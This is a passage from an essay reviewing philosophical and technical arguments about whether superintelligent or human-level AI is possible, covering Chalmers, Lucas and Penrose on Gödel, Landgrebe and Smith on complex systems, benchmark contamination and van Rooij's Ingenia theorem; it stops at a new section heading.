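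A critic could reply that people are already close to the highest possible intelligence. Deutsch makes the related argument that people can already understand anything comprehensible. Chalmers doubts that people are so close to the limit, but he concedes that he has no "knockdown argument" that AI++, his term for superintelligence, is possible. Chess programs now play far better than any person, which gives his doubt some support, though chess is only a small part of intelligence.

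The third premise relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the thesis that if one system is more intelligent than another by some proportion, it can design systems that are more intelligent than the other's designs by at least the same proportion. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink with every generation, so that intelligence levelled off. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. That is logically correct, but it leaves open whether such a generation will always follow. Chalmers agrees that the proportionality thesis is the most promising place to attack his argument.

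A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of the argument for an intelligence explosion. A "superteacher" is better than any existing teacher, and teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers and set off a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, probably because pupils' brains limit what they can learn, however good the teaching. The parody doesn't refute the original argument, because an AI designer could change the system that does the learning. But it shows that the argument needs evidence, since the same reasoning can be applied to a process that soon stops.

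Machines could also pass the human level without designing anything better than themselves. Suppose that a program does research as well as one good human researcher, and its owner runs 10,000 copies, each at ten times human speed. In a year they do

10,000 × 10 = 100,000 researcher-years of work.

The copies produce 100,000 times as much as one researcher if output is proportional to effort, but only √100,000, or about 316, times as much if output grows with the square root of effort, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work or run out of easy problems.

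Even 316 times is a large margin over any individual. But superintelligence also requires breadth, and a program that matched people only at research would not gain breadth by running more copies. If the program matched people at nearly every kind of thinking, its copies together could count as a collective superintelligence compared with individuals.

The 100,000 copies would look less impressive beside human organisations. The square-root rule would apply to people too, so an institute of 100,000 human researchers would also produce 316 times as much as one researcher. The copies would add only about 1 per cent to the total effort of the world's roughly nine million researchers. If they all joined a field of 10,000 people, they would multiply its effort by 11, but under the square-root rule its output would rise only by a factor of √11, or about 3.3. That would probably not meet Bostrom's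 definition of collective superintelligence, which requires a system to vastly outperform any existing group.

More output of the same quality can't always replace better thinking. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who chose each move by vote. Adding people also can't reduce the time needed for a chain of reasoning whose steps depend on each other, though faster thinking can.

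Chalmers gives a more extreme example, a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. If there were 300 geniuses, the being would do about 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> times as much work as one of them in the same time. Even under the square-root rule, its output would be more than 200,000 times that of one genius. Chalmers thinks the gap between such a being and a person would be at least as large as the gap between a person and a dog. In his 2010 paper he had assumed that extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence, so whether to call the being superintelligent is partly a choice of definition, but that choice wouldn't change its effects on the world.

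Copying and speed therefore make the last two steps easier to defend. A sceptic who accepts that a computer could match people at nearly everything would have to explain why nobody could run many fast copies of it. The most likely explanation is cost, which would make this kind of superintelligence impossible in practice rather than in principle.

### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that no machine can equal the human mind uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions and exact rules for proving statements from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic, there are true statements about whole numbers that the system cannot prove.

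Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem by constructing a statement, usually called G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, G would be false, and the system would contradict itself about what it can prove. So if the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, which makes G true. A consistent system of this kind also cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

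The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, drew a conclusion about minds in four steps:

1. A machine has a finite number of basic operations and built-in assumptions, so someone could write them down as a formal system. Whatever the machine asserts is a theorem of that system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a statement G that it cannot assert.
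3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot. This holds for every machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Engineers could add G to the machine's axioms, but that would create a new machine with a new G. They could also program the machine to add one such statement after another, but Lucas replies that Gödel's method still applies to the enlarged system. He compares the debate to a game in which the other side must name a specific machine and he then finds something it cannot do.

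Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and gave a version based on computations that never stop. Suppose a procedure A contains every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation runs forever. Given a program and an input, A stops only if it has established that the program will never stop on that input. Now number all the programs, and apply A to each one with its own number as the input. This is itself a computation, so it is one of the numbered programs, say number *k*. Running program *k* on input *k* is then the same as using A to check whether program *k* runs forever on *k*. If this computation stopped, A would have shown that it never stops, which is a contradiction. So it runs forever, and mathematicians who know that A is reliable know this too, although A can never establish it. Penrose concluded that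 mathematicians do not use any procedure that they could know to be reliable.

Hilary Putnam made the most common objection in 1960. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. Logicians can be confident of this for some simple systems, but nobody has checked a system that reproduces everything a mathematician might assert. Even experts can be wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege thought his logical foundation for arithmetic was sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

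Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people may be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that an inconsistent formal system can prove anything, whereas people reject most statements and correct contradictions when they find them. He thinks a person can reasonably claim, on informal grounds, to be consistent. But then a machine should be allowed informal grounds too. It could keep one list of proved theorems and another of claims that it believes but might withdraw, and the second list could include the claim that the first is consistent. Lucas would answer that both lists together form a larger system with its own G. But he could know that this new G is true only if he knew that a list of fallible beliefs contains no contradiction, and he has no good reason to think so.

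Machines can also reason about the consistency of other systems. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen used an assumption from outside ordinary arithmetic to prove that arithmetic is consistent. Given this assumption, a computer can check his proof and then derive the Gödel sentence G of ordinary arithmetic. A mathematician who accepts the proof relies on the same assumption.

In 1967 Paul Benacerraf argued that the reasoning leaves open the possibility that a person is a machine but can't find out which one, or can't show that its program is reliable. Penrose thought this unlikely because mathematicians break a proof down into simple, obvious steps rather than follow mysterious rules. But a very complicated process can produce simple steps. A neural network with billions of parameters can write a proof that a short program checks line by line, even though nobody understands how the network found it.

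*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, meant to avoid the problem of checking the system first. Suppose a mathematician, Ada, assumes that she is the formal system F. She is certain that her own reasoning is sound, so she concludes that F is sound, and that it remains sound with the extra axiom "Ada is F". She can then see that the Gödel statement of this enlarged system is true. But she has derived it from the assumption that she is F, so the enlarged system should be able to derive it too, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. Penrose infers that Ada is not F.

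Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found this argument more interesting than the first but thought it failed because Ada is certain that she is sound. He argued that this certainty leads to a contradiction by itself, even if she isn't a machine, so she should give it up before she rejects the idea that she is F. Penrose replied that the contradiction doesn't have to arise if she vouches only for a restricted class of beliefs, such as beliefs that particular computations never stop. The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, called the book a "bravura performance" but found technical errors in its treatment of Gödel's theorems. Penrose accepted that there were slips but maintained that his main argument survived them.

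Gödel himself was more cautious, arguing in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human mind could ever solve, or both. If some consistent machine can prove everything that people could ever prove, then the machine's Gödel statement is true and people can never prove it. Gödel favoured the view that the mind surpasses machines, but he didn't claim to have proved it. Lucas and Penrose need a reason to reject the second possibility, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

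If Lucas is right, though, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that it would be impossible to build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people. But superintelligence requires a machine to greatly exceed people in *nearly* all domains, and Lucas allows for that. He writes that machines may outdo minds in nearly every respect, and that the question that defeats them is "niggling, even trivial". He wants to show that minds and machines differ, whichever is superior. He also allows that people might one day build something so complicated that it has a mind, though he would then no longer call it a machine.

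According to John McCarthy's *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), Penrose holds that nobody can construct an artificial mind without new physics. Penrose looked for that physics in quantum processes inside neurons. If he is right, no ordinary computer can reproduce human mathematical insight, and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is false in the form that limits nature to what a Turing machine can compute. This impossibility is also method-relative, because a device that used the new physics might succeed.

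### A Gödel-style theorem about trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved a narrower result that doesn't depend on human insight. They consider a system that can answer a question or abstain, and they define three properties:

- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate.
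- The system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three properties.

The proof resembles Penrose's version of the Gödel argument. It uses a system A that judges whether programs always stop, and a program that runs A on its own code. If A answers that the program always stops, the program runs forever. If A gives any other answer or abstains, the program stops at once. An accurate A can never answer that the program always stops, because the answer would then be false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can prove this in a few lines, but A cannot give the correct answer.

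Something similar can happen to a person. If a man who never answers wrongly is asked, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", he has to keep quiet, because both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. An onlooker who trusts him can work out that he will keep quiet and that the correct answer is therefore "no". The onlooker needn't be more intelligent than he is, since all that matters is that the question is about someone else. Likewise, a second AI system that trusted A could solve the problem that A can't, using the same short proof as a person.

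Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to systems whose answers involve randomness and to some problems that a computer could solve by brute force. For any number of steps *T*, they construct a program that does not stop within *T* steps. People who trust the system have a short proof of this, but the system must run for almost *T* steps to reach the same conclusion. They also relax the demand for perfect accuracy, requiring only that a system's probabilities be within 0.25 of the true ones. If such a system always finishes its calculations, there is still a program that stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent and on which the system always abstains. Designers can build a new system that solves the problem the old one could not, but the same construction then produces another problem that the new system cannot solve.

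The theorem has little bearing on capability because its standard for human-level reasoning allows no exceptions. A system that cured every disease and proved every open conjecture in mathematics would not count as "human level" if it had to abstain on one program written to refer to the system itself. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that a system could solve a vast number of other problems. They don't claim that human reasoning is superior overall.

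The theorem matters more to anyone who wants a guarantee, because it means an engineer cannot build a verifier that never makes a mistake and also confirms every safe program its users can confirm. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly argue that limits of the Gödel and Turing kind rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. The survey assumes from the start that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour that achieves its goals, and they did not infer from these limits that machines cannot be intelligent.

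## The argument that intelligence cannot be modelled mathematically

Gödel-style theorems concern specially constructed problems. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that mathematics rules out far more. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition of a 2022 book, argue that no machine could ever equal human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, answer their critics and insist that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

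1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. To engineer a machine with that capability, people would need a mathematical model of such a system.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system.
4. So nobody can engineer the machine.

If this is right, superintelligence is impossible too. The two authors hold that computers execute algorithms and that algorithms implement mathematical models, so a faster computer doesn't help without a model to run on it. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a shortage of computing power. It doesn't depend on a non-physical mind either, because the authors are materialists who accept that the brain produces intelligence.

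Landgrebe and Smith first made the argument about conversation, in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They argued that an AGI would have to master human dialogue and that nobody could program a machine to do so. They thought the machine-learning methods behind automatic translation would not work for open conversation, and programmers had no explicit model of dialogue to use instead. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, retells an example from Landgrebe and Smith's book about how long to pause before replying. The right length depends on whether the speakers are at a cocktail party or a memorial dinner, how they feel, and whether one of them has just looked at a phone.

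Chatbots have since gone further than the 2019 argument suggests. For example, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in most five-minute text conversations. This is far from mastering every kind of dialogue, but a machine could be a superintelligence without that mastery, even if it mistimed its pauses in some social settings.

### What makes a system complex

A system can have many parts without being "complex" in the book's sense. A jet engine has thousands of parts, but engineers can predict its behaviour from equations, so in the book's terms it is a "logic system". *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) lists the seven features the book uses to identify complex systems.

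| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolution | The system gains and loses parts, and even its kinds of part can change |
| Element-dependent interaction | Different kinds of part affect each other in different ways |
| Force overlay | Several of the basic forces of physics act at once |
| Non-ergodicity | An average over many possible states does not predict one history |
| Drivenness | Outside energy keeps the system from settling down |
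| Context dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start grow into large ones |

Living bodies have all seven features, according to the book, and nobody disputes that such systems are hard to predict. But *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) points out that the book also describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable technology. If that is part of the definition, the third premise is trivially true, and the first premise assumes what the book is meant to prove. If the seven features are the whole definition, the book has to show that no system with those features has an adequate model.

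The word "adequate" makes this difficult, because by the book's own definition, which Simon quotes, a model can be adequate if its errors don't matter for the purpose at hand. Tomorrow's weather forecast is good enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella, though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now. Nobody has an exact general theory of turbulence, but aircraft fly through turbulent air safely because engineers only need to know how large the forces on the wings can get.

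Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, call a weather forecast a partial emulation of the weather and hold that machines can at best partially emulate the mind. This leaves open how intelligent a partial emulation could be.

### The average gambler and the typical gambler

The formal core of the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories. For a quantity *X* that varies over time, this means

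lim<sub>*T*→∞</sub> (1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*].

The left side is the average along a single history as it gets longer, and the right side is the average over every history that could have happened. The two sides are equal for rolls of a fair die. One person who rolls all year and a stadium of people who each roll once will both average about 3.5. A process is non-ergodic if the two averages differ, or if the average along one history never settles.

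Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler bets repeatedly on a fair coin. Heads multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average growth factor per round is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which looks like a gain of 5 per cent. But over a long run a gambler gets about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The growth factor per round along a single history is therefore

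√0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5 per cent.

Suppose each gambler in a large crowd starts with £100. After two rounds the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, although three gamblers in four have lost money. After 100 rounds a few enormous winners have pulled the average up to about £13,000, but the typical gambler has 52 pence and only about one in seven is ahead.

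The bet shows that an average over a crowd can be a very poor guide to what will happen to one member of it. But the bet has an exact mathematical model, from which both growth factors come, so it doesn't show that non-ergodic processes can't be modelled mathematically. The tosses are also ergodic, even though the gambler's wealth is not, so someone who watched one gambler for long enough could learn the odds and advise others not to play.

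Landgrebe and Smith accept that the bet is a simple case and say that it doesn't generalise to real complex systems, because those lack recurrent patterns. In that case the obstacle is the lack of patterns, and they need evidence for it beyond non-ergodicity. Human behaviour has plenty of patterns, and they grant that language models get syntax mostly right.

### From the bet to machine learning

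In the standard form of machine learning, training reduces the average error of a model *f* on *n* examples, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*:

*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), *y<sub>i</sub>*),

where ℓ measures how wrong each answer is. The developer hopes that a low average on these examples means a low average in use. Statisticians can prove that it probably does, provided that there are enough examples for the type of model and that the new cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of situations in the same proportions.

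Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the mix of inputs a model receives in use will always differ from the mix it was trained on. On their account, even excellent results in training and testing don't guarantee that the model will perform well later.

However, a non-ergodic process doesn't have to change its mix. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, then tosses the chosen coin forever. Half of the tosses across all possible histories are heads, but each history is all heads or all tails, so the process is non-ergodic. It is still easy to learn, because anyone who sees the first toss knows all the others. The past becomes a poor guide only if the process changes, for example if someone swaps the coins halfway through.

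Human affairs do change like this. Saba's (2022) review, also called *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, describes the book's example of self-driving cars, whose collective behaviour could change the rules of the traffic they had learned to drive in. The claim that data will keep changing is therefore plausible, whether or not the process is ergodic.

But a system may still succeed on unfamiliar cases without a statistical guarantee that it will. Suppose it gets 2 per cent of familiar cases wrong, and one case in ten is unlike anything in its training. Its overall error rate is 1.8 per cent if it gets all the unfamiliar cases right, and 11.8 per cent if it gets them all wrong. Statistical theory can't determine where in this range the true rate lies, because that depends on how much of what the system learned applies to the unfamiliar cases. Similarly, a pupil who has practised addition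 only on three-digit numbers has no statistical guarantee of success with ten-digit ones, but will succeed if they
 learned the method rather than memorising the answers.

Weather is one of the comparisons Landgrebe and Smith use. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GraphCast, a neural network trained on weather records from 1979 to 2017. On later weather it beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90 per cent of their measures. Its forecasts still become less accurate further ahead, as expected for a chaotic system. So a system can learn a useful partial model of a chaotic process from past data, and Landgrebe and Smith would need to explain why no partial model could be good enough for general intelligence.

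### A brain of 10<sup>26</sup> particles

One common objection to Landgrebe and Smith's view is that the brain is physical, so a universal computer could simulate it if the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is true. They call the principle an unproven conjecture, but their better reply is that it doesn't provide the model needed for the simulation. A particle-by-particle simulation would need the equations for roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, their exact starting state, and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has this information or can measure it. Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had this information.

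Even tiny nervous systems have proved difficult to model. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's review of the first edition, mentions a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped all the neurons' connections but still cannot model the worm's behaviour.

But a simulation might not need to include every particle. Although nobody could list the positions of the roughly 10<sup>25</sup> atoms in a glass of water, anyone can predict what will happen if it stays on a hot stove. Rapaport uses the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a balloonist, for whom most information about individual atoms in the balloon would be worse than useless. Nobody yet knows how much detail about a brain is essential to its intelligence, so the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> shows only that the most detailed kind of simulation is infeasible.

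Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain and could not predict an open environment. But people can't predict an open environment either, so this inability doesn't count against the simulation's intelligence.

They reply similarly to people who infer from the universal approximation theorem that a neural network could represent intelligent behaviour. George Cybenko and others proved around 1989 that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes, over a bounded range of inputs. Their reply, which is correct, is that the theorem doesn't show that training would find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate. The theorem can't settle what trained networks will be able to do, so people have to test them.

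### What the benchmark audit found

Benchmarks, the standard sets of problems used to compare AI systems, also have flaws. Believers in AGI often cite rising scores on them. SWE-bench, for example, has 2,294 problems from real software projects, and a model has to change the code so that it passes the project's tests. The best systems solved nearly 80 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked.

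In February 2026, as Landgrebe and Smith report, OpenAI announced that it would stop publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 82 of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which strongly suggests that the solutions had been in the training data.

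Memorised answers inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct answers lower it. The auditors chose problems that a model had trouble with, so the figure of 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

Landgrebe and Smith cite SWE-bench Pro, whose designers tried to keep its problems out of training data, as evidence that scores were too high. Leading models scored about 23 per cent when it came out in 2025, compared with more than 70 per cent for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems are also longer and harder, which explains some of the gap.

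They also report that some commercial models could guess a wrong option that researchers had hidden in a multiple-choice question, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. Some developers privately tried many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result. They see these cases as instances of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

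Flawed benchmarks can't establish that machines have general intelligence, but the authors say it would be a mistake to treat the flaws as proof that AGI is impossible. They accept that models keep improving, if more modestly, on tests that resist contamination, but they expect machines to fail on suitably designed tests with constantly renewed data.

### Whether anyone has to model the brain

The second premise, that engineers need a model of the system that produces intelligence, is open to a more basic objection. Developers train language models on what people have written, without modelling the brains that produced it. The resulting programs don't have to work the way brains do.

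Rapaport distinguishes between simulating an ability and emulating it. A machine simulates someone's arithmetic if it gives the same answers, and emulates it if it also reaches them in the same way. A pocket calculator does only the first. Rapaport thinks that AGI requires only simulation, and that the simulation only has to be good enough to fall somewhere within the wide range of human ability.

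A defender of the book could reply that a trained network is itself a mathematical model, so the premise is still true. But this uses "model" in a second sense, since a network is a mathematical function that needn't be a model *of a brain*. The difficulty of describing 10<sup>26</sup> particles is a reason to doubt that anyone will model a brain in full, but it has no bearing on functions that a computer finds by training on behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith's argument from changing data does apply to those functions, but it shows only that success is not guaranteed.

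The book also argues more briefly, in a way meant to cover every program, that a computer is a logic system, so anything that runs on it is a process of a logic system and can model only logic systems. Simon replies that this confuses what a program runs on with what it represents. He mentions the Game of Life, a grid of squares, each on or off, in which a simple rule sets every square's next state using the states of its eight neighbours. The rule is known, but in general people have to run a pattern to find out what it will do.

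Landgrebe and Smith answered that such programs imitate only some aspects of a complex system's output. That may be true, but if superintelligence is defined by performance, it requires only the relevant aspects, such as correct proofs and workable designs.

Saba calls the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against AGI, but thinks people can build systems they can't model. His example is a program that rewrites itself as it runs. No general method can predict what such programs will do, yet an ordinary computer can run them. Engineers need instructions they can carry out, and they may have those without being able to predict the result.

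### How good a partial model has to be

Rapaport also accuses the book of demanding perfection. The book calls inexact predictions insufficient for an AGI meant to replace people in complex tasks, and it requires self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't meet that standard, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement.

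The authors deny that perfection plays any part in their argument and say that nobody has any idea how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness. This is hard to reconcile with their own description of language models as partial models of a complex system. If partial models exist and perfection isn't necessary, they have to say how good a model must be and why nobody could make one that good.

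Simon adds that copying a particular person is much harder than building something with the same general ability. The SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine, could not reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing. Musicians still made music with it, and anyone who says it wasn't music has to explain why those variations were essential. Similarly, a critic who points to a difference between brains and computers has to show that intelligence depends on that difference.

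People also live among complex systems that they can't model, so the same premises might seem to imply that people can't cope either. Simon argues that the answer depends on what coping means. If it means controlling events as well as someone with adequate models could, people don't cope. They can't foresee next month's weather, so they pack both sun cream and an umbrella, and most investors fail to beat the market. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, a computer can do that too.

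Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the coping argument Simon attributed to them was flawed, but denied making it. In their 2026 paper, they write that the brain can respond suitably to a new situation without preparation, even though mathematics can't model the processes involved. They call this ability intelligence. On this view, a machine can only follow a mathematical model, which a person doesn't need.

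But an algorithm doesn't have to model a situation to respond well to it. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it bumps into something can find its way around furniture that nobody described to it. Research is far harder than vacuuming, and simple rules may not be enough for it. To show that no algorithm would be enough, the authors would have to identify something in the brain that no algorithm can match. That would be hard for them, because they are materialists and don't claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if its details were known.

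Rapaport goes further and suggests that partial models may be necessary for intelligence. He quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that every model has to leave some things out, because anyone who tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

### "Impossible" and "unobtainable"

The book claims that AGI is impossible in principle. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, it attributes this to "a priori reasons of mathematics" rather than a lack of data, hardware or brainpower. It also compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport objects that a claim of mathematical impossibility needs a proof, such as Turing's proof about the halting problem, and that the book doesn't contain one. He thinks the book shows at most that nobody has a suitable method now, but treats this as if no method could exist.

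He also doubts that the book covers all existing methods. For example, it says a computer can handle three types of logic, and Rapaport names three more.

Landgrebe and Smith consider whether new mathematics could help. They say it would have to be a greater advance than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and remarks that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. Saba likewise thinks "never" is a very long time. Neither critic shows that the necessary mathematics is likely to be developed, so their point is only that the book hasn't ruled it out.

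The 2026 paper is less consistent about the kind of impossibility. In it, Landgrebe and Smith still say that no machine will ever achieve AGI and that the behaviour of complex systems is "out of scope for mathematics". But they also write that their claim, the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, is compatible with brain simulation being possible in principle. That is a claim of practical impossibility, specifically the epistemic kind. Their point about 10<sup>26</sup> particles supports this weaker claim for detailed brain simulation. To extend it to AGI, they would have to show that every way of building an AGI requires the same knowledge.

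The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an earlier critic of AI, ran into a similar difficulty. In 1972 he argued that computers could not acquire human-like intelligence because they have no body, childhood or culture. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig later remarked that his arguments applied mainly to systems that followed logical rules and did not learn. Fjelland, who accepts the impossibility argument and places Landgrebe and Smith's book in Dreyfus's tradition, thinks Dreyfus was basically right anyway. Fjelland disagrees with Landgrebe and Smith only about the book's title, because machines without general intelligence could still spread propaganda and weaken human skills.

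The Astral Codex Ten reviewer was less persuaded, writing that the book rests very strong conclusions on "strong but leaky propositions". The reviewer also suggests that complexity may not stop people from building an intelligent machine, since they often build things they don't understand, but it could stop them from proving that the machine is safe.

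## The argument that learning human-level ability would take too much computation

Landgrebe and Smith think nobody could obtain a mathematical model of human intelligence. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues instead assume that a program with human-like behaviour exists, and they accept that a computer might run it quickly. They argue that finding the program through machine learning would take an astronomical amount of computation. Their argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

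### How cost grows with size

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>. It runs in exponential time if that number grows like 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The table gives the running times on a computer that does a billion steps per second.

| Size *n* | *n*<sup>3</sup> steps | 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps |
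|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 125 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster would hardly help with the last column, because it could handle inputs only about 10 units larger in the same time. Computer scientists therefore usually call a problem tractable only if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

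A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether any setting of some yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list, such as "A or B is true" and "B and C are not both true". With 100 variables there are 2<sup>100</sup> settings, but a computer can check any one of them quickly.

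A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, but nobody has proved it.

Even if they are right, NP-hardness is about the worst case. It means that no polynomial-time algorithm solves *every* instance, but many instances may still be easy, including most of those that come up in practice. For example, a computer can solve a SAT problem in polynomial time if each condition mentions at most two variables (a version called 2-SAT), however many variables there are in total.

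### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of what people do. They call the task AI-by-Learning. Ingenia has a limit *K* on the length of the program and a way to draw samples from a distribution *D*. Each sample pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program no longer than *K* for an algorithm *A* that, with probability at least *δ*(*n*), satisfies

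Pr<sub>*s*∼*D<sub>n</sub>*</sub>[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

Here *n* is the number of bits that describe a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* contains the human-like ones for situation *s*. The fraction is the success rate of a random choice. If 8 of 128 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 6.25 per cent of the time, and *A* has to beat that by *ε*(*n*). Both *δ*(*n*) and *ε*(*n*) can be small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed *d*, so an advantage of 1/*n*<sup>2</sup> is enough but 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> is too small.

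This is a very low standard, and Ingenia has other advantages that real engineers lack. The data contain no errors or bias, a suitable program certainly exists, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the task is intractable even with these advantages, the real task must be at least as hard.

To prove that it is intractable, they show that a fast method for Ingenia's task would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no fast solution. In that problem someone can draw samples of *n*-bit inputs, each with a one-bit answer, and knows that one of two things is true:

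1. Some efficient program of length at most *k* always gives the right answer.
2. No program of length at most *k* is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*n<sup>c</sup>*</sup>, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. For large *n*, this is barely better than tossing a coin.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable to determine which, given the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, even ones that use randomness.

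Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method M. Anyone could run M many times on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviours, then test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best. If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly have produced one that clearly beats chance, and if no program beats chance, M cannot have produced one that does. So M would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

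They conclude that people could build a human-like mind in principle but not in practice, and that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that errs in exponentially many situations. They also argue that engineers couldn't escape the theorem's limit by building a mind in pieces, because if making and joining the pieces took little computation, so would making the whole mind.

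Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reports a stronger claim from van Rooij, that human-level AGI is "impossible" and that there will never be enough computing power to create it through machine learning. The theorem describes how the required computation grows as situations become more complex, but it doesn't specify how complex a situation must be before the computation becomes infeasible. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that human-level AGI is decades away or that it will never be created.

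### Guerzhoy's reply

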